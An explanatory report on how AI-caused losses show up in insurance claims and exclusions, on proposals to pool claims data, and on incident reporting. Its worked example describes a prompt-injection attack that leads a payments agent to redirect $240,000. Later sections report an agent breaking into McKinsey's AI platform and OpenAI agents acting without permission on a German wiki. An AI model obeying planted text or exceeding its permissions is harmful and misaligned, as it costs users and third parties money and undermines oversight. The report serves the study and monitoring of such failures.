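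Insurers are reluctant to say in advance which policies cover AI losses. In September 2026, the insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM described four AI loss scenarios, including one in which a defective output harms a third party. They said each scenario engages different policies but did not say which ones, as Hinton (2026) points out in *One AI Failure, Four Policies*.

Chubb, another large insurer, says that AI multiplies existing perils such as fraud and hacking rather than creating new categories of claim. If so, adding "AI" to the list of cause codes would be a mistake, because an adjuster would have to choose between "AI" and "fraud" for a theft that involved a faked video. A separate field for AI's role would avoid this. Allianz Commercial, the German insurer's business arm, has proposed four categories that could go in such a field:

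- In a direct AI loss, the AI system's own output or action does the harm, as with the roofer. Allianz's example is a truck crash whose victim says that a driver-assistance system failed to detect a vehicle in its blind spot.
- In an AI-related loss, AI matters but the harm comes from something around it. Investors may sue a company for exaggerating what its AI can do, which lawyers call AI washing.
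- In an AI-accelerated loss, criminals use AI. A deepfake video call tricked an employee of the engineering firm Arup into sending them about $25 million.
- In an AI-dependency loss, something else fails and the company can't manage without its AI. Allianz handled a case in which an outage hit a large retailer's supply chain platform. Warehouses that relied on AI forecasts went back to paper, and workers picked the wrong products.

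Usually only the direct losses would reveal a new kind of AI failure. A total that combines all four could double because of shareholder lawsuits even if the software worked as well as before. Hinton (2026) reports in *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* that Allianz is building a system to track AI claims by cause across all its lines of business.

### Who covers AI, who excludes it and who stays silent

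*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) maps the market as of May 2026. It lists 55 threats, from hallucinations to hijacked browser agents, and 26 insurance items: 14 AI-specific products and add-ons, six ordinary kinds of policy, and six exclusions or expected exclusions. Three people independently coded every pairing of threat and insurance item, using insurers' public materials, regulatory filings and press reports, and then discussed their disagreements.

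| Position | Pairings | Share of pairings with a known position |
|---|---|---|
| Covers the threat | 243 | 52.7% |
| Silent or unclear | 127 | 27.5% |
| Excludes the threat | 91 | 19.7% |
| Not relevant, or too little evidence | 969 | |

This doesn't mean that insurers cover half of all AI losses. More than half of the items are AI-specific products, and a start-up's policy with few customers counts as much as the standard cyber cover of all the large insurers together. General liability appears only through its exclusions. Leung and colleagues also counted a threat as covered if the insurer's marketing mentioned it, and they call the share an upper bound.

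CSIS writes that people generally agree today's policies cover AI. A Geneva Association table that CSIS reprints seems to show the opposite. It sets 14 AI risks against the eight main lines of corporate insurance and marks 90 of the 112 combinations "Excluded." But many of these probably pair a risk with a policy that was never meant to cover it. For example, only specialty policies cover patent infringement, whether or not AI is involved.

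Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of RAND read insurers' filings with state regulators. Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, reports that they found some insurers that exclude AI, some that cover it explicitly, and a third, larger group that doesn't mention it. They identified the third group by elimination, so its size is uncertain. Still, most AI losses that reach an insurer today are probably recorded in ordinary claim files under ordinary codes.

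### Counting lawsuits, claims and payments

The roofer's lawsuit is public once it is filed. It becomes a claim when the chatbot company asks an insurer to respond, and a paid loss only if the insurer spends money on lawyers or a settlement. If the company is uninsured, it can lose the lawsuit without a claim ever being made. Some claims also involve no lawsuit, such as a store's claim for mistaken refunds. Published figures on AI losses often don't clearly separate lawsuits, claims and paid losses.

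The best evidence from insurers' own files is a November 2026 report by Allianz Commercial, *Artificial intelligence: loss scenarios and claims developments*. According to LiveNews.co.nz's *Allianz* (2026), which reprints the announcement, Allianz is tracking AI-related claims worth millions of euros, but AI would not rank among the top 20 causes of loss for commercial insurers. In Allianz's 2026 survey of what businesses fear, by contrast, AI rose from tenth to second. The announcement's figure for industry losses from cases like vehicle accidents and shareholder suits, "in the region of US$100mn", is an estimate of what such cases could cost, not of what insurers have paid.

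Allianz says the confirmed losses are almost certainly "just the tip of the iceberg," because insurers record many AI losses under other headings and most are not set up to track them. This is plausible, since the roofer's claim would be missed in this way. But there would also be few confirmed claims if AI had caused few insured losses. Allianz also has a commercial interest in the larger estimate, because it sells insurance and advice on managing risk. Insurers could test the explanation by reading a random sample of closed professional, cyber and crime claim files for signs of AI, much as IBHS read 270 files after Hurricane Charley.

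Other available figures count incidents or lawsuits. RAND used one public database of incidents and one of lawsuits. Allianz cites MIT's count of incidents and counts of securities suits from Cornerstone Research and The D&O Diary. CSIS cites Stanford's AI Index, the investment research firm Wolfe Research, and Testudo, a start-up that sells AI liability insurance.

| Source of the count | What it counts | Number |
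|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, used by RAND | Public incidents involving generative AI | 713 |
| MIT AI Risk Initiative | AI incidents in 2025 | 453 |
| Stanford AI Index | AI incidents in 2025 | 362 |
| Database of AI Litigation, used by RAND | Lawsuits over generative AI | 249 |
| Testudo | US lawsuits over generative AI, 2020 to 2025 | Over 700 |
| Wolfe Research | Consumer lawsuits over AI against US businesses in 2025 | About 800 |
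| The D&O Diary | US securities class actions over AI, January to August 2026 | 22 |

The lawsuit counts differ so much that they must be based on different definitions. Wolfe Research found more lawsuits in one year than Testudo found in six. Testudo's count is nearly three times the one RAND used.

The types of lawsuit help explain the second gap. In RAND's data, 150 of the 249 lawsuits (60%) concern intellectual property or improper training of models. According to Risk & Insurance, copyright and patent cases make up about 23% of the tally of over 700, which would be about 160 lawsuits. The two sources may therefore include similar numbers of intellectual property suits and differ mainly in the number of other suits, which is about 100 in RAND's data and more than 500 in the tally.

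Testudo's growth figures also suggest a broad definition. CSIS reports that Testudo's cumulative count rose 978% between 2021 and 2025. If the total was just over 700 in 2025, it was about 65 in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Testudo worked with the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re on Hill and Pocock's *Smart Systems, Blind Spots*, which warns that ordinary policies may not cover AI losses, and it has an interest in showing that such lawsuits are increasing. The lawsuits very likely are increasing, since all the counts that cover several years are rising, but the latest year's 137% growth rate shouldn't be taken as the growth rate of harm.

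These counts are also a poor guide to what insurers will pay. Reuters' *Growing AI liability risks outpace policyholders' ability to address them* (2025) cites Testudo's median of $4 million for damages in settled AI lawsuits. That figure excludes ongoing lawsuits and presumably those with secret terms. CSIS notes that losses from generative AI inventing, faking or copying things have ranged from 812 Canadian dollars, in Air Canada's case, to $1.5 billion.

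RAND's incident data has a different bias, toward harms that attract public attention. Of the 713 incidents, 599 (84%) involve misinformation and deepfakes, which draw attention in a way that a chatbot mispricing an insurance quote doesn't. Sellers (2026) observes in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* that businesses that merely use AI "barely register in the data yet." Those are the businesses that buy ordinary insurance, so neither public source gives much idea of what their claims would look like.

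A companion study matched Leung and colleagues' threats against 3,054 public AI incidents from 2024 to 2026 and found no cases of model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy that occurs when the world changes but a model stays the same. Seven insurance products cover drift. It may rarely do serious harm, but it may also go unreported because a slow decline gives journalists no event to write about. A company that has insured its model's accuracy has a reason to measure it, so drift is a good candidate for an AI failure that claims data could reveal and incident reports miss.

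### Losses that never become claims

Developers bear some of the largest losses themselves. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit over pirated books in its training data. Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) calls it the largest copyright settlement in history. CSIS writes that Anthropic is paying from its own balance sheet. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports from the company's prospectus that insurance "didn't fully pay for" the settlement, so insurers may have paid part of it. Either way, insurers' payment records would understate the loss.

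OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, much less than the lawsuits against it could cost. Both companies have reportedly considered setting up a captive, an insurer owned by the business it insures. A captive keeps claims records like any other insurer, but the developer owns them and has little reason to share them with a pool.

Developers also limit how much customers can recover from them. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. A store that pays $1,000 a month and loses $120,000 through a faulty model could recover at most $12,000 from OpenAI. The store and its insurer would bear the rest. Several developers make an exception for intellectual property and promise to cover customers who are sued over it. For most other failures, the insurers of ordinary businesses are in the position State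 Farm was in with the Firestone tires. They may have the evidence, but they don't insure the company that made the product.

Some errors cost money without anyone noticing. Suppose an AI system approves 200,000 supplier invoices a year and overpays one in 400 of them by $150. The company loses $75,000 in 500 overpayments, each too small to make anyone check. Employees also use public AI tools without approval, as Hinton notes in describing the Allianz report. If one of them pastes a wrong figure from a chatbot into a bid, the company may discover the mistake but never learn where it came from.

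Victims may also have no insurance. The FBI put Americans' losses from AI-related cybercrime in 2025 at $893 million. Insured companies lost some of that money, but a retiree who sends savings to a scammer using a cloned voice often has no policy that covers the loss. The scammer also has no insurer that the retiree could seek payment from.

Other harms are spread too thinly for anyone to claim. A fake video of a politician might mislead a million voters, but none of them could show a financial loss. If many employers use the same hiring software and it ranks one group of applicants slightly too low, each rejected applicant knows only that they didn't get the job. A class action can combine many small losses, and there is one over alleged discrimination by Workday's hiring software. But somebody has to suspect a pattern of harm before suing over it, so class actions are a poor way to discover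 one.

### How exclusions distort the record

The insurance industry began adding AI exclusions on a large scale in 2026. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording as well as grading towns, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI that January. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes them:

- CG 40 47 removes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury from general liability cover.
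- CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury, the part that would cover the roofer's defamation suit.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from cover for a company's products and finished work.

The wording defines generative AI as a trained system that can create "content or responses," which clearly includes chatbots. Lyons gives the example of a badly calibrated vision system that approves a whole run of defective parts. Such a system outputs only "pass" or "fail," and courts may have to decide whether that is a response.

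Some insurers have gone further. W. R. Berkley filed an exclusion for claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. The exclusion extends to professional liability and directors' and officers' cover. CSIS counts more than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026. It also cites an April 2026 report in The Information that state regulators had approved more than 80% of such requests.

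These figures measure permission to exclude AI, not actual exclusions. AIG filed an exclusion but said it had no current plans to use it. The Insurance Services Office's forms appear in more than 80% of US property and casualty policies, but RAND has no data on how many insurers have adopted the AI exclusions. Jergler's sources expect adoption to remain unclear until insurers renew their policies.

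If the exclusions do spread, recorded AI claims could fall while AI losses rise. Suppose 10,000 firms have general liability policies and AI losses are spread evenly among them:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI losses | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Firms with an AI exclusion | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| AI losses under policies that still cover them | 800 | 600 |
| Covered losses per 100 firms still covered | 10 | 15 |

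The number of covered losses falls by a quarter in a year when actual losses rise by half. An analyst can recover the true trend by counting only the firms that still have cover, as in the last row, but only if insurers record which policies contain the exclusion and the remaining firms resemble the others. Insurers will presumably be quickest to exclude AI losses for the customers they consider riskiest, so the remaining firms would look safer than the market as a whole.

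Exclusions also give people a reason not to mention AI. Under W. R. Berkley's wording, an allegation that AI was involved may be enough for the insurer to refuse the claim. The roofer wants the chatbot company's insurer to pay, so the roofer's lawyer has reason to allege careless research and leave out the chatbot. The chatbot company has the same incentive when it describes the case to its insurer. Under silent coverage, neither had much to gain from leaving out the chatbot.

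An insurer that wants to rely on an AI exclusion has to check whether AI was involved in a loss, which it had no reason to do under silent coverage. Refused claims could therefore become a useful list of suspected AI losses. But the list would rarely show why the AI failed, and customers who know about the exclusion may stop reporting AI losses at all.

### Policies written for AI

Insurers created a market for cyber insurance when they excluded hacking from ordinary policies. Abraham and Sharkey expect AI insurance to develop the same way and point out that cyber insurance is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. AI-specific policies should produce much cleaner records than silent coverage does. An insurer that covers AI errors must establish that one occurred, and it can ask before the sale which model the customer uses and for what. The claim file would then contain the information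 missing from the roofer's claim.

Most of these policies are new. Armilla launched its AI liability policy in April 2025 and raised its limit to $25 million in January 2026. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout works, launched in July 2025 and offers up to $50 million. Testudo began selling cover in January 2026, and HSB, a Munich Re subsidiary, began offering it to small businesses in March. These limits would be ample for a furniture store but would have covered only a small part of Anthropic's settlement.

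The number of customers matters more for early warning than the size of the coverage limits. If AI policies produced claims as often as American cyber policies did in 2024, an insurer with 1,000 AI policies would receive about 11 claims a year, spread across hallucinations, discrimination, leaked data and everything else it covers. Two claims with the same unfamiliar cause would be worth investigating, but the insurer would need far more to measure a trend.

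The customers aren't typical either. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company ties its cover to an audit of the customer's AI system, which should keep out some of the firms most likely to have a bad failure. Cover for a single incident can also be split between policies. Coalition sells an add-on that pays for responding to a deepfake, but whether the stolen money is replaced depends on the wording of the victim's crime policy. The insurer with "deepfake" in its records might therefore see only the smaller part of the loss.

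Adding AI cover to ordinary policies may improve claims data more than selling it separately, because it reaches customers who would never buy a separate policy. CFC, a specialist insurer, added it to seven product lines in June 2026. Before offering cover, Beazley's underwriters now ask customers structured questions about how they manage AI. Neither step guarantees useful claim files. The cyber insurance market took about twenty years to mature, by CSIS's estimate, and its insurers still often learn the cause of a breach by phone.

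Munich Re's aiSure, which dates from 2018, is the closest product to an early-warning system. A company that sells an AI system guarantees its performance to customers, and Munich Re insures that guarantee. Leung and colleagues, working from public materials rather than the contracts, note that the premium grows with use of the system and that the seller keeps reporting to Munich Re. Munich Re should therefore know the exposure as well as the losses, and could notice several systems getting worse at once before anyone sued. But it does not publish detailed loss data for aiSure, and Leung and colleagues found no AI-specific product with a published history of how its claims developed.

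## Proposals to pool AI claims

An insurer with a thousand AI policies might receive two claims a year with the same unfamiliar cause. If several insurers combined their files, they would have a better chance of noticing a pattern. In July 2026 Trout and colleagues proposed a shared database for this purpose, as part of a plan for the whole AI insurance market. The plan has 37 authors, including employees of Aon, QBE, Generali, OpenAI and Anthropic, but only Trout is committed to everything in it. Trout and three of the others work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance.

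### One loss on the proposed form

A company that runs an AI agent can log the agent's failures in detail, but it knows little about failures at other companies. Researchers who collect news reports learn about many companies, but in much less detail. Trout and colleagues think insurers could get both breadth and detail by combining claims with near misses, lawsuits and public reports. They would also include decades of claims over professional negligence and faulty products, which give a rough idea of what a similar AI mistake might cost.

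Suppose a restaurant-supply wholesaler uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. A software vendor built the agent on a model rented from a developer. On May 11 the agent visits a supplier's website and then changes the supplier's bank details in the wholesaler's records. Over the next nine days it pays $240,000 into a stranger's account. The wholesaler finds out on June 2, when the supplier complains that it hasn't been paid. Someone may have hidden an instruction to the agent in the page's text, an attack called prompt injection, but by June the page looks normal.

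The first column below lists the fields that Trout and colleagues propose.

| Field | What the adjuster could enter | What might stay unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | The agent changed a supplier's bank details and paid a stranger | Why it changed them |
| System type | A text-based agent, the vendor's product version and the name of the model | Which version of the model was running that day |
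| Deployment | In use, for the wholesaler's own accounts | Nothing important |
| Type of harm | Economic loss, and perhaps crime | Whether anyone attacked the agent |
| Estimated loss | $240,000, less anything the bank recovers | How much the bank will recover |
| Companies and people involved | Wholesaler, supplier, vendor and developer | Who took the money |
| Root cause | Suspected prompt injection | Whether the page ever contained an instruction |
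| Forensic data | A log of the agent's actions, if the wholesaler kept one | What happened inside the model |
| Dates, place and source | May 11 to 20, Ohio, claim file | Whether the same thing happened elsewhere before May 11 |

The root cause matters most for early warning, but the adjuster is unlikely to be sure of it. Trout and colleagues want investigators to look beyond the immediate technical failure. The vendor may have let the agent change bank details without a person's approval, the web page may have contained a planted instruction, and the agent may have treated text it was reading as an order from its user. All three could be true at once, and each calls for a different repair.

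Trout and colleagues suggest that one way to tell whether the fault lies in the developer's model or the vendor's software is to give the model the same task without that software. They acknowledge that material the agent found online may have changed or disappeared since the incident. Even with a saved copy of the page, the test might be inconclusive, because a model doesn't respond identically every time. If it obeys text planted on the page once in 50 attempts, there is about a two-in-three chance that 20 attempts won't reproduce the failure (0.98^20 ≈ 0.67).

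Such investigations cost money. Trout and colleagues would ask for forensic reports on major claims, but they don't say how large a major claim is. A new failure may first appear as many modest losses. If forty companies each lose $50,000, the total is $2 million, but perhaps no single claim is large enough to justify a report. Insurers could address this by also investigating a random sample of small AI claims.

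### What the form leaves out

Trout and colleagues call their list preliminary and leave the full template to a later paper. The list doesn't include the date the insurer learned of the loss. Without that date, nobody could measure the reporting delays that make losses in recent months look lower than they are.

Insurers would also have to agree on categories. Allianz has four for AI losses, while CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, has developed six "AI Event Families." If each insurer uses a different scheme, an analyst will have to reclassify all the claims before counting them.

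The form has no field for exposure either. Exposure data would have to come from the partnerships with model developers that Trout and colleagues recommend. They also want regulators to collect the number of AI policies in force.

Incident counts can mislead without a measure of exposure, such as how much AI is used. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company's own figures are an example. It estimates that an index of AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while usage grew about 4.5-fold each year. Over the two years, incidents rose about fourfold and usage about 20-fold, so incidents per unit of usage fell by about 80%. A database that counted only incidents would have shown a steep rise, though the company considers the data too noisy to support strong conclusions.

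Trout and colleagues also advise insurers, for now, to exclude losses caused by failures of the underlying model, because one faulty model could produce more claims at once than insurers can afford. This would make the database less useful, since a pool would be most valuable for these losses. Refused claims could still reveal a shared flaw, but only if insurers added them to the pool.

Analysts would also need to know who still has cover for AI. CSIS wants state regulators to set a deadline for insurers to declare whether their policies in each line of business cover AI, exclude it or don't mention it. Lloyd's of London phased in a similar requirement for cyber risk from January 2020.

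### A federal database

CSIS proposes a database at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops standards but doesn't regulate companies. Companies could report routine failures voluntarily, under rules modeled on a long-running system for reporting aviation near misses. A separate, compulsory part would cover severe incidents in health care and critical infrastructure. Trout and colleagues also propose voluntary reporting to a federal database and compulsory disclosure of severe incidents.

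| | Insurers' shared database | Federal database, voluntary part | Federal database, compulsory part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the data | Insurers | Companies that choose to report | Companies that have a severe incident |
| What protects them | Anonymity | Anonymity and a "safe harbor" | Exemption from court discovery and public-records requests |
| Does it need a new law? | No | No, according to CSIS | Probably |

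The wholesaler's loss would fall under the voluntary part, where protection is weakest. CSIS acknowledges that only legislation can protect reports from disclosure in lawsuits or public-records requests. If NIST opened the voluntary part without a new law, reports would lack the protection lawyers care about most after a breach. The safe harbor is also uncertain, because NIST can't promise that other agencies won't act on what a company reports.

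CSIS expects actuaries to estimate base rates once enough incidents accumulate in each sector, but doesn't specify whether insurers would see individual reports or only totals. Either way, to calculate a rate, actuaries would need to know how many companies in the sector use AI and how many of those report their failures.

CSIS describes a "remarkable consensus" in favor of its database, which would start as a voluntary system. CSIS counts academic critics of AI insurance among the supporters, along with Trout and colleagues, the Brussels think tank Bruegel and the state of Illinois. But the critics want regulators to require standardized reporting, and an Illinois law signed in July 2026 already requires frontier AI developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, so neither is an endorsement of starting with voluntary reporting.

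### What already exists

There is little sign that anyone has begun pooling AI claims across insurers. Trout and colleagues write that "some major brokers" already run information-sharing programs, but they cite only a 2025 publication by Kevin Kalinich of Aon, one of their co-authors. A broker helps its clients deal with many insurers, so Aon's files could form a small pool limited to its own clients. Allianz's planned tracking system would cover only Allianz's claims, and CyberAcuView was set up to pool cyber data.

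Public bodies have made more progress with incident reports than with claims. The EU's AI Act requires reports of severe incidents involving high-risk systems, though Trout and colleagues note that much of the data will go only to regulators. The US government's AI Action Plan recommended a center for sharing information about AI security, but the effort appears to have stalled. The center would in any case have focused on critical infrastructure, leaving out most businesses that use AI agents.

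Some insurers want to share more. *From Data Silos to Shared Insights* (Pilko, 2025) calls for insurers, technology companies and businesses to exchange information about AI failures. Pilko runs the North American business of the insurer AXA XL. In one of her hypothetical cases, an AI system that reads medical scans becomes less accurate after imaging technology changes. An insurer that receives performance data from several health care clients notices the trend and helps develop a monitoring tool. Sharing performance data could reveal the problem before anyone makes a claim, but the clients would have to keep sending it while nothing seemed wrong. Pilko acknowledges that privacy, competition and legal restrictions are obstacles.

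### How sensitive AI failures are

Trout et al. and CSIS both argue that information about AI failures is less sensitive than information about security breaches. A description of an unrepaired security flaw can help hackers, but a chatbot's rate of false answers can't. According to CSIS, disclosing that an AI system approved a fraudulent invoice also gives attackers "nothing comparable."

That is true of the fact that an AI system failed, but not always of the details. If the wholesaler's file quoted the hidden text that fooled the agent, a thief could copy that text onto other websites. Trout and colleagues themselves list an incident in which an AI agent broke into an internal AI platform at the consulting firm McKinsey and within two hours could rewrite the instructions that governed the platform's AI. A full account of that attack would be as dangerous as a breach report until McKinsey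 had repaired the flaw. Transcripts of an agent's work can also contain customers' names and trade secrets, which someone would have to remove.

Fear of lawsuits could also keep AI failures secret, as it does with breaches. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, warn that this secrecy could stop insurers from collecting details about incidents. Both also worked on the earlier study of lawyers' control over breach investigations.

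Trout and colleagues consider anonymity an "eminently solvable engineering problem." A pool could probably conceal the wholesaler's identity, at least once it held many similar cases, but not the developer's, because analysts need the model's name to find a flaw in that model. A developer would therefore have reason to resist the pool even if its customers were willing to contribute.

### What antitrust law allows

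American insurers can legally pool their loss records. The McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 shields them from much of federal antitrust law, though Trout notes that it doesn't protect an overt boycott. Congress passed the act after the Supreme Court decided that insurance sold across state lines was subject to federal antitrust law, according to a Cato Institute paper. That decision had threatened insurers' joint price-fixing arrangements. In 1989, the Insurance Services Office voluntarily gave up one practice related to setting rates, but insurers could still pool data, according to another Cato Institute paper.

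Trout and colleagues conclude that antitrust law doesn't prevent insurers from pooling claims, but they consider it an obstacle to agreements on policy wording and minimum requirements for customers. If pooled claims revealed a harm, antitrust law could therefore make it harder for insurers to agree on new wording or requirements in response.

Suppose the pool showed that 40 of 2,000 agents built on one model had made wrongful payments, compared with 5 of 2,000 built on another. Insurers could probably share those figures. But if they agreed not to insure anyone who used the first model, its developer could accuse them of a boycott, so they would be safer deciding separately. Trout and colleagues want reinsurers, industry bodies and regulators to convene joint efforts, so that competing insurers don't make such agreements among themselves.

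A pool that also collected data from model developers might need more legal protection, because developers aren't insurers. A partial precedent is the antitrust policy statement on sharing cybersecurity information that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issued in 2014.

### Whether insurers would share in time

Trout and colleagues regard competition as the main obstacle to pooling, since insurers profit from knowing more than their competitors. But they say an insurer's private data should soon lose its value, because the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete without help doubles about every four months.

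Claims data about an AI model loses its competitive value once the model is replaced, so insurers lose less by sharing it but also have a reason to wait. Suppose an insurer learns in March that agents built on a certain model make expensive payment errors, and the developer replaces the model in July. For four months, the insurer can charge customers who use those agents more or turn them away. It would lose that advantage by telling the pool in March, but if it waits until July, the warning comes too late to help anyone. A pool could therefore collect plenty of accurate data without giving any useful warnings.

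An insurer has a reason to tell the developer about an error immediately, since fixing it would reduce the insurer's claims. That incentive might be enough if one insurer had seen the error often enough to recognize it. For a rarer error, insurers would need to compare cases before anyone knew there was something to report.

Trout and colleagues argue that insurers would gain more from a larger AI insurance market than they would lose by sharing claims data. But an insurer that contributed nothing would benefit from the larger market too. An AI pool could make access depend on contributions, as Verisk's cyber exchange does, and require members to report promptly.

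Trout and colleagues concede that valuable claims data can take "a year or more" to influence the rest of an insurer's work, so prompt reporting matters. Many of the lessons will be out of date by then, because agents could handle tasks eight times as long after a year if that length doubles every four months. Trout and colleagues want claims to work as a "timely sensor," but their recommendations for the database include no deadline for entering a case. A pool could accept a brief entry when the customer first notifies the insurer and add the cause later. The wholesaler's loss would then appear in June, even if the investigation took until the following year.

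### Do insurers make their customers safer?

The proposals revive an older debate about whether insurers can do some of the work of regulators. In an article that the Cato Institute published in condensed form, the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue that insurers can. They say regulators are generally no better informed than others and don't earn more for good results, whereas an insurer has to estimate the harm an activity may cause and loses money if the estimate is wrong.

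According to Trout, Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz call this the "regulation thesis" and are skeptical of it. Insurance can make people less careful because someone else will pay for their mistakes, which is called moral hazard. Deductibles and inspections may only offset that carelessness. Skeptics also cite insurers that failed to coordinate or helped customers hide information.

Abraham and Sharkey nevertheless expect the insurance market to handle AI liability. Abraham's two views are consistent, because an insurer can price AI losses and pay for them without preventing any.

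*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) applies the skeptical argument to AI. Cyber insurers already had their own claims data when ransomware surprised them, and many customers' premiums then doubled or tripled. The insurers usually set prices by a company's revenue and industry, so better security earned little or no discount.

Schwarcz and Wolff are more hopeful about driverless cars, because crashes are hard to hide and may be frequent enough to support good predictions. They expect much worse data on AI agents and chatbots. For instance, if a criminal uses AI to find a flaw and write malware, the victim and the insurer may never learn that AI was involved.

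*Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, published on the OECD's AI policy site, gives a more favorable account of cyber insurance. It credits insurers' requirements with improving security across many companies and recommends the same approach for AI. Security also improved for other reasons, so the best evidence for that view would be a comparison of similar companies with and without those requirements.

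Trout, who did this research before joining the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, replies that insurers can reduce harm when companies are already taking too little care. AI developers are racing for customers, and each would like the others to pay for safety research. Even roughly priced premiums can help, because a company that deploys more AI pays more. But Trout finds that insurers have much less potential to reduce small losses or harm from products, where market forces already give companies reasons to take care. A pool of ordinary AI claims would contain many such losses.

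Even if the skeptics are right about insurers, claims data could still be useful because others can act on it. Anesthesiologists, for example, found dangerous practices in insurers' files and changed their own profession's rules. The skeptics' doubts about the data are a more serious problem for the proposals, because no one can learn what caused a harm from files that don't record it.

Schwarcz and Wolff therefore want regulators to require companies to report AI harms now. They point out that California passed the first American law requiring notice of personal data breaches in 2002. The federal law on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure followed only in 2022, after officials spent years hoping insurers would collect the data.

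## Whether claims or incident reports would show a new AI failure first

Compulsory reporting of the kind Schwarcz and Wolff want barely exists for AI, so most public knowledge of AI failures comes from news stories. The AI Incident Database has collected these stories publicly since November 2020. Anyone can submit an article, and editors, some of them volunteers, check it and link it to an incident (Dixon and Frase, *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, 2024). The database held 547 incidents in September 2023 and 1,200 in October 2025.

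The OECD launched a second collection, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, in 2023. It searches the web for news articles about AI failures and classifies them automatically. A failure can appear in either collection long before anyone files a claim, but a journalist first has to hear of it and think it is news. Even then, a report can take days, weeks or months to enter a database, according to *Scheming in the wild* (2026).

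### How much the news misses

Databases built from news reports overrepresent large companies in English-speaking countries, and *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) acknowledges this bias in its own data. They are also likely to miss harms that develop slowly. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that growing dependent on a chatbot rarely produces a single event that someone could report.

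California requires companies that test driverless cars there to report every collision within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The state received up to 22 collision reports a month. The database never had more than four driverless-car incidents in a month, and had none in more than half of the months. The correlation between the two series was 0.12, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together and 0 that they were unrelated.

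News reports of driverless-car incidents came an average of 170 days after the event. This delay doesn't explain most of the mismatch between the two series, because shifting one by up to six months in either direction barely improved the correlation. For deepfakes, the median delay since 2021 was one day.

One of the researchers works for the organization that runs the database, so they had little reason to make it look bad. But most collisions are minor, and the database was never meant to count them. The comparison shows that news stories are a poor measure of how often a known failure happens. A single story could still be the first sign of a new failure, as it was when an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo driving around a school bus.

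The gap is much larger for chatbots. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, looked for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. The OECD monitor had 77 matching entries for the United States in 2025, but only three individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles. They estimated that about 4 million American conversations that year fit the description. That estimate is probably too high, because they applied OpenAI's results on deliberately challenging conversations to all conversations about suicide, but a number a hundred times smaller would still be 40,000.

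The trend was misleading too. The estimate rose to 2.4 million conversations for 2024, so the harm seemed to be growing, but the number of people raising the subject with chatbots grew faster. By the researchers' figures, the share of these conversations with a bad answer fell from 60% to about 33%.

Adjusting for use can also give an earlier warning. Reports of deepfakes surged in 2023, but when Abraham and colleagues adjusted the counts for media attention and the popularity of eight open-source deepfake tools, they found that the increase had begun in March 2022. They used data up to September 2025, so it is not clear that anyone could have recognized the change at the time.

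### Confidential reports in aviation

CSIS would model a voluntary federal AI database on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, as would Trout and colleagues. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics use the aviation system to report near misses and their own mistakes. NASA, which doesn't regulate aviation, runs the system and removes names from the reports. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), generally won't penalize people for an unintentional violation if they report it within ten days.

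Keeping incident reporting separate from the regulator matters. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied reporting in nine industries and found that systems rarely succeed at both learning from mistakes and punishing them, because people who fear a fine won't volunteer information. The FAA also has at least eight voluntary reporting programs of its own for different groups of aviation workers.

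Reporting in aviation can be nearly complete. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the FAA. But these collisions are easier to notice than some AI failures, because a bird often leaves remains on the plane, while an AI agent's wrong refund looks like any other refund. AI developers and the businesses that use their products are best placed to report AI failures, yet most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society.

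### What developers disclose

Developers keep records of what their models do, so they can see failures that never reach the news. In September 2026 OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary framework for disclosing cases in which its models acted against instructions or without permission, along with six reports. Twelve days earlier, outside researchers had exposed a case that OpenAI had kept quiet, in which its agents wrote roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers. The researchers reconstructed the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

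By October 16 OpenAI had published 19 cases. Most dated from May or June, and the company found or disclosed them months later, as Forlini reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). The list also included a case from October 6, so the delay isn't inevitable.

The list also doesn't show how many outsiders the agents affected. OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations of such activity by September 26, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). One case can involve many organizations, so the larger number doesn't mean that OpenAI was hiding cases. A developer that searches its records and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that does neither.

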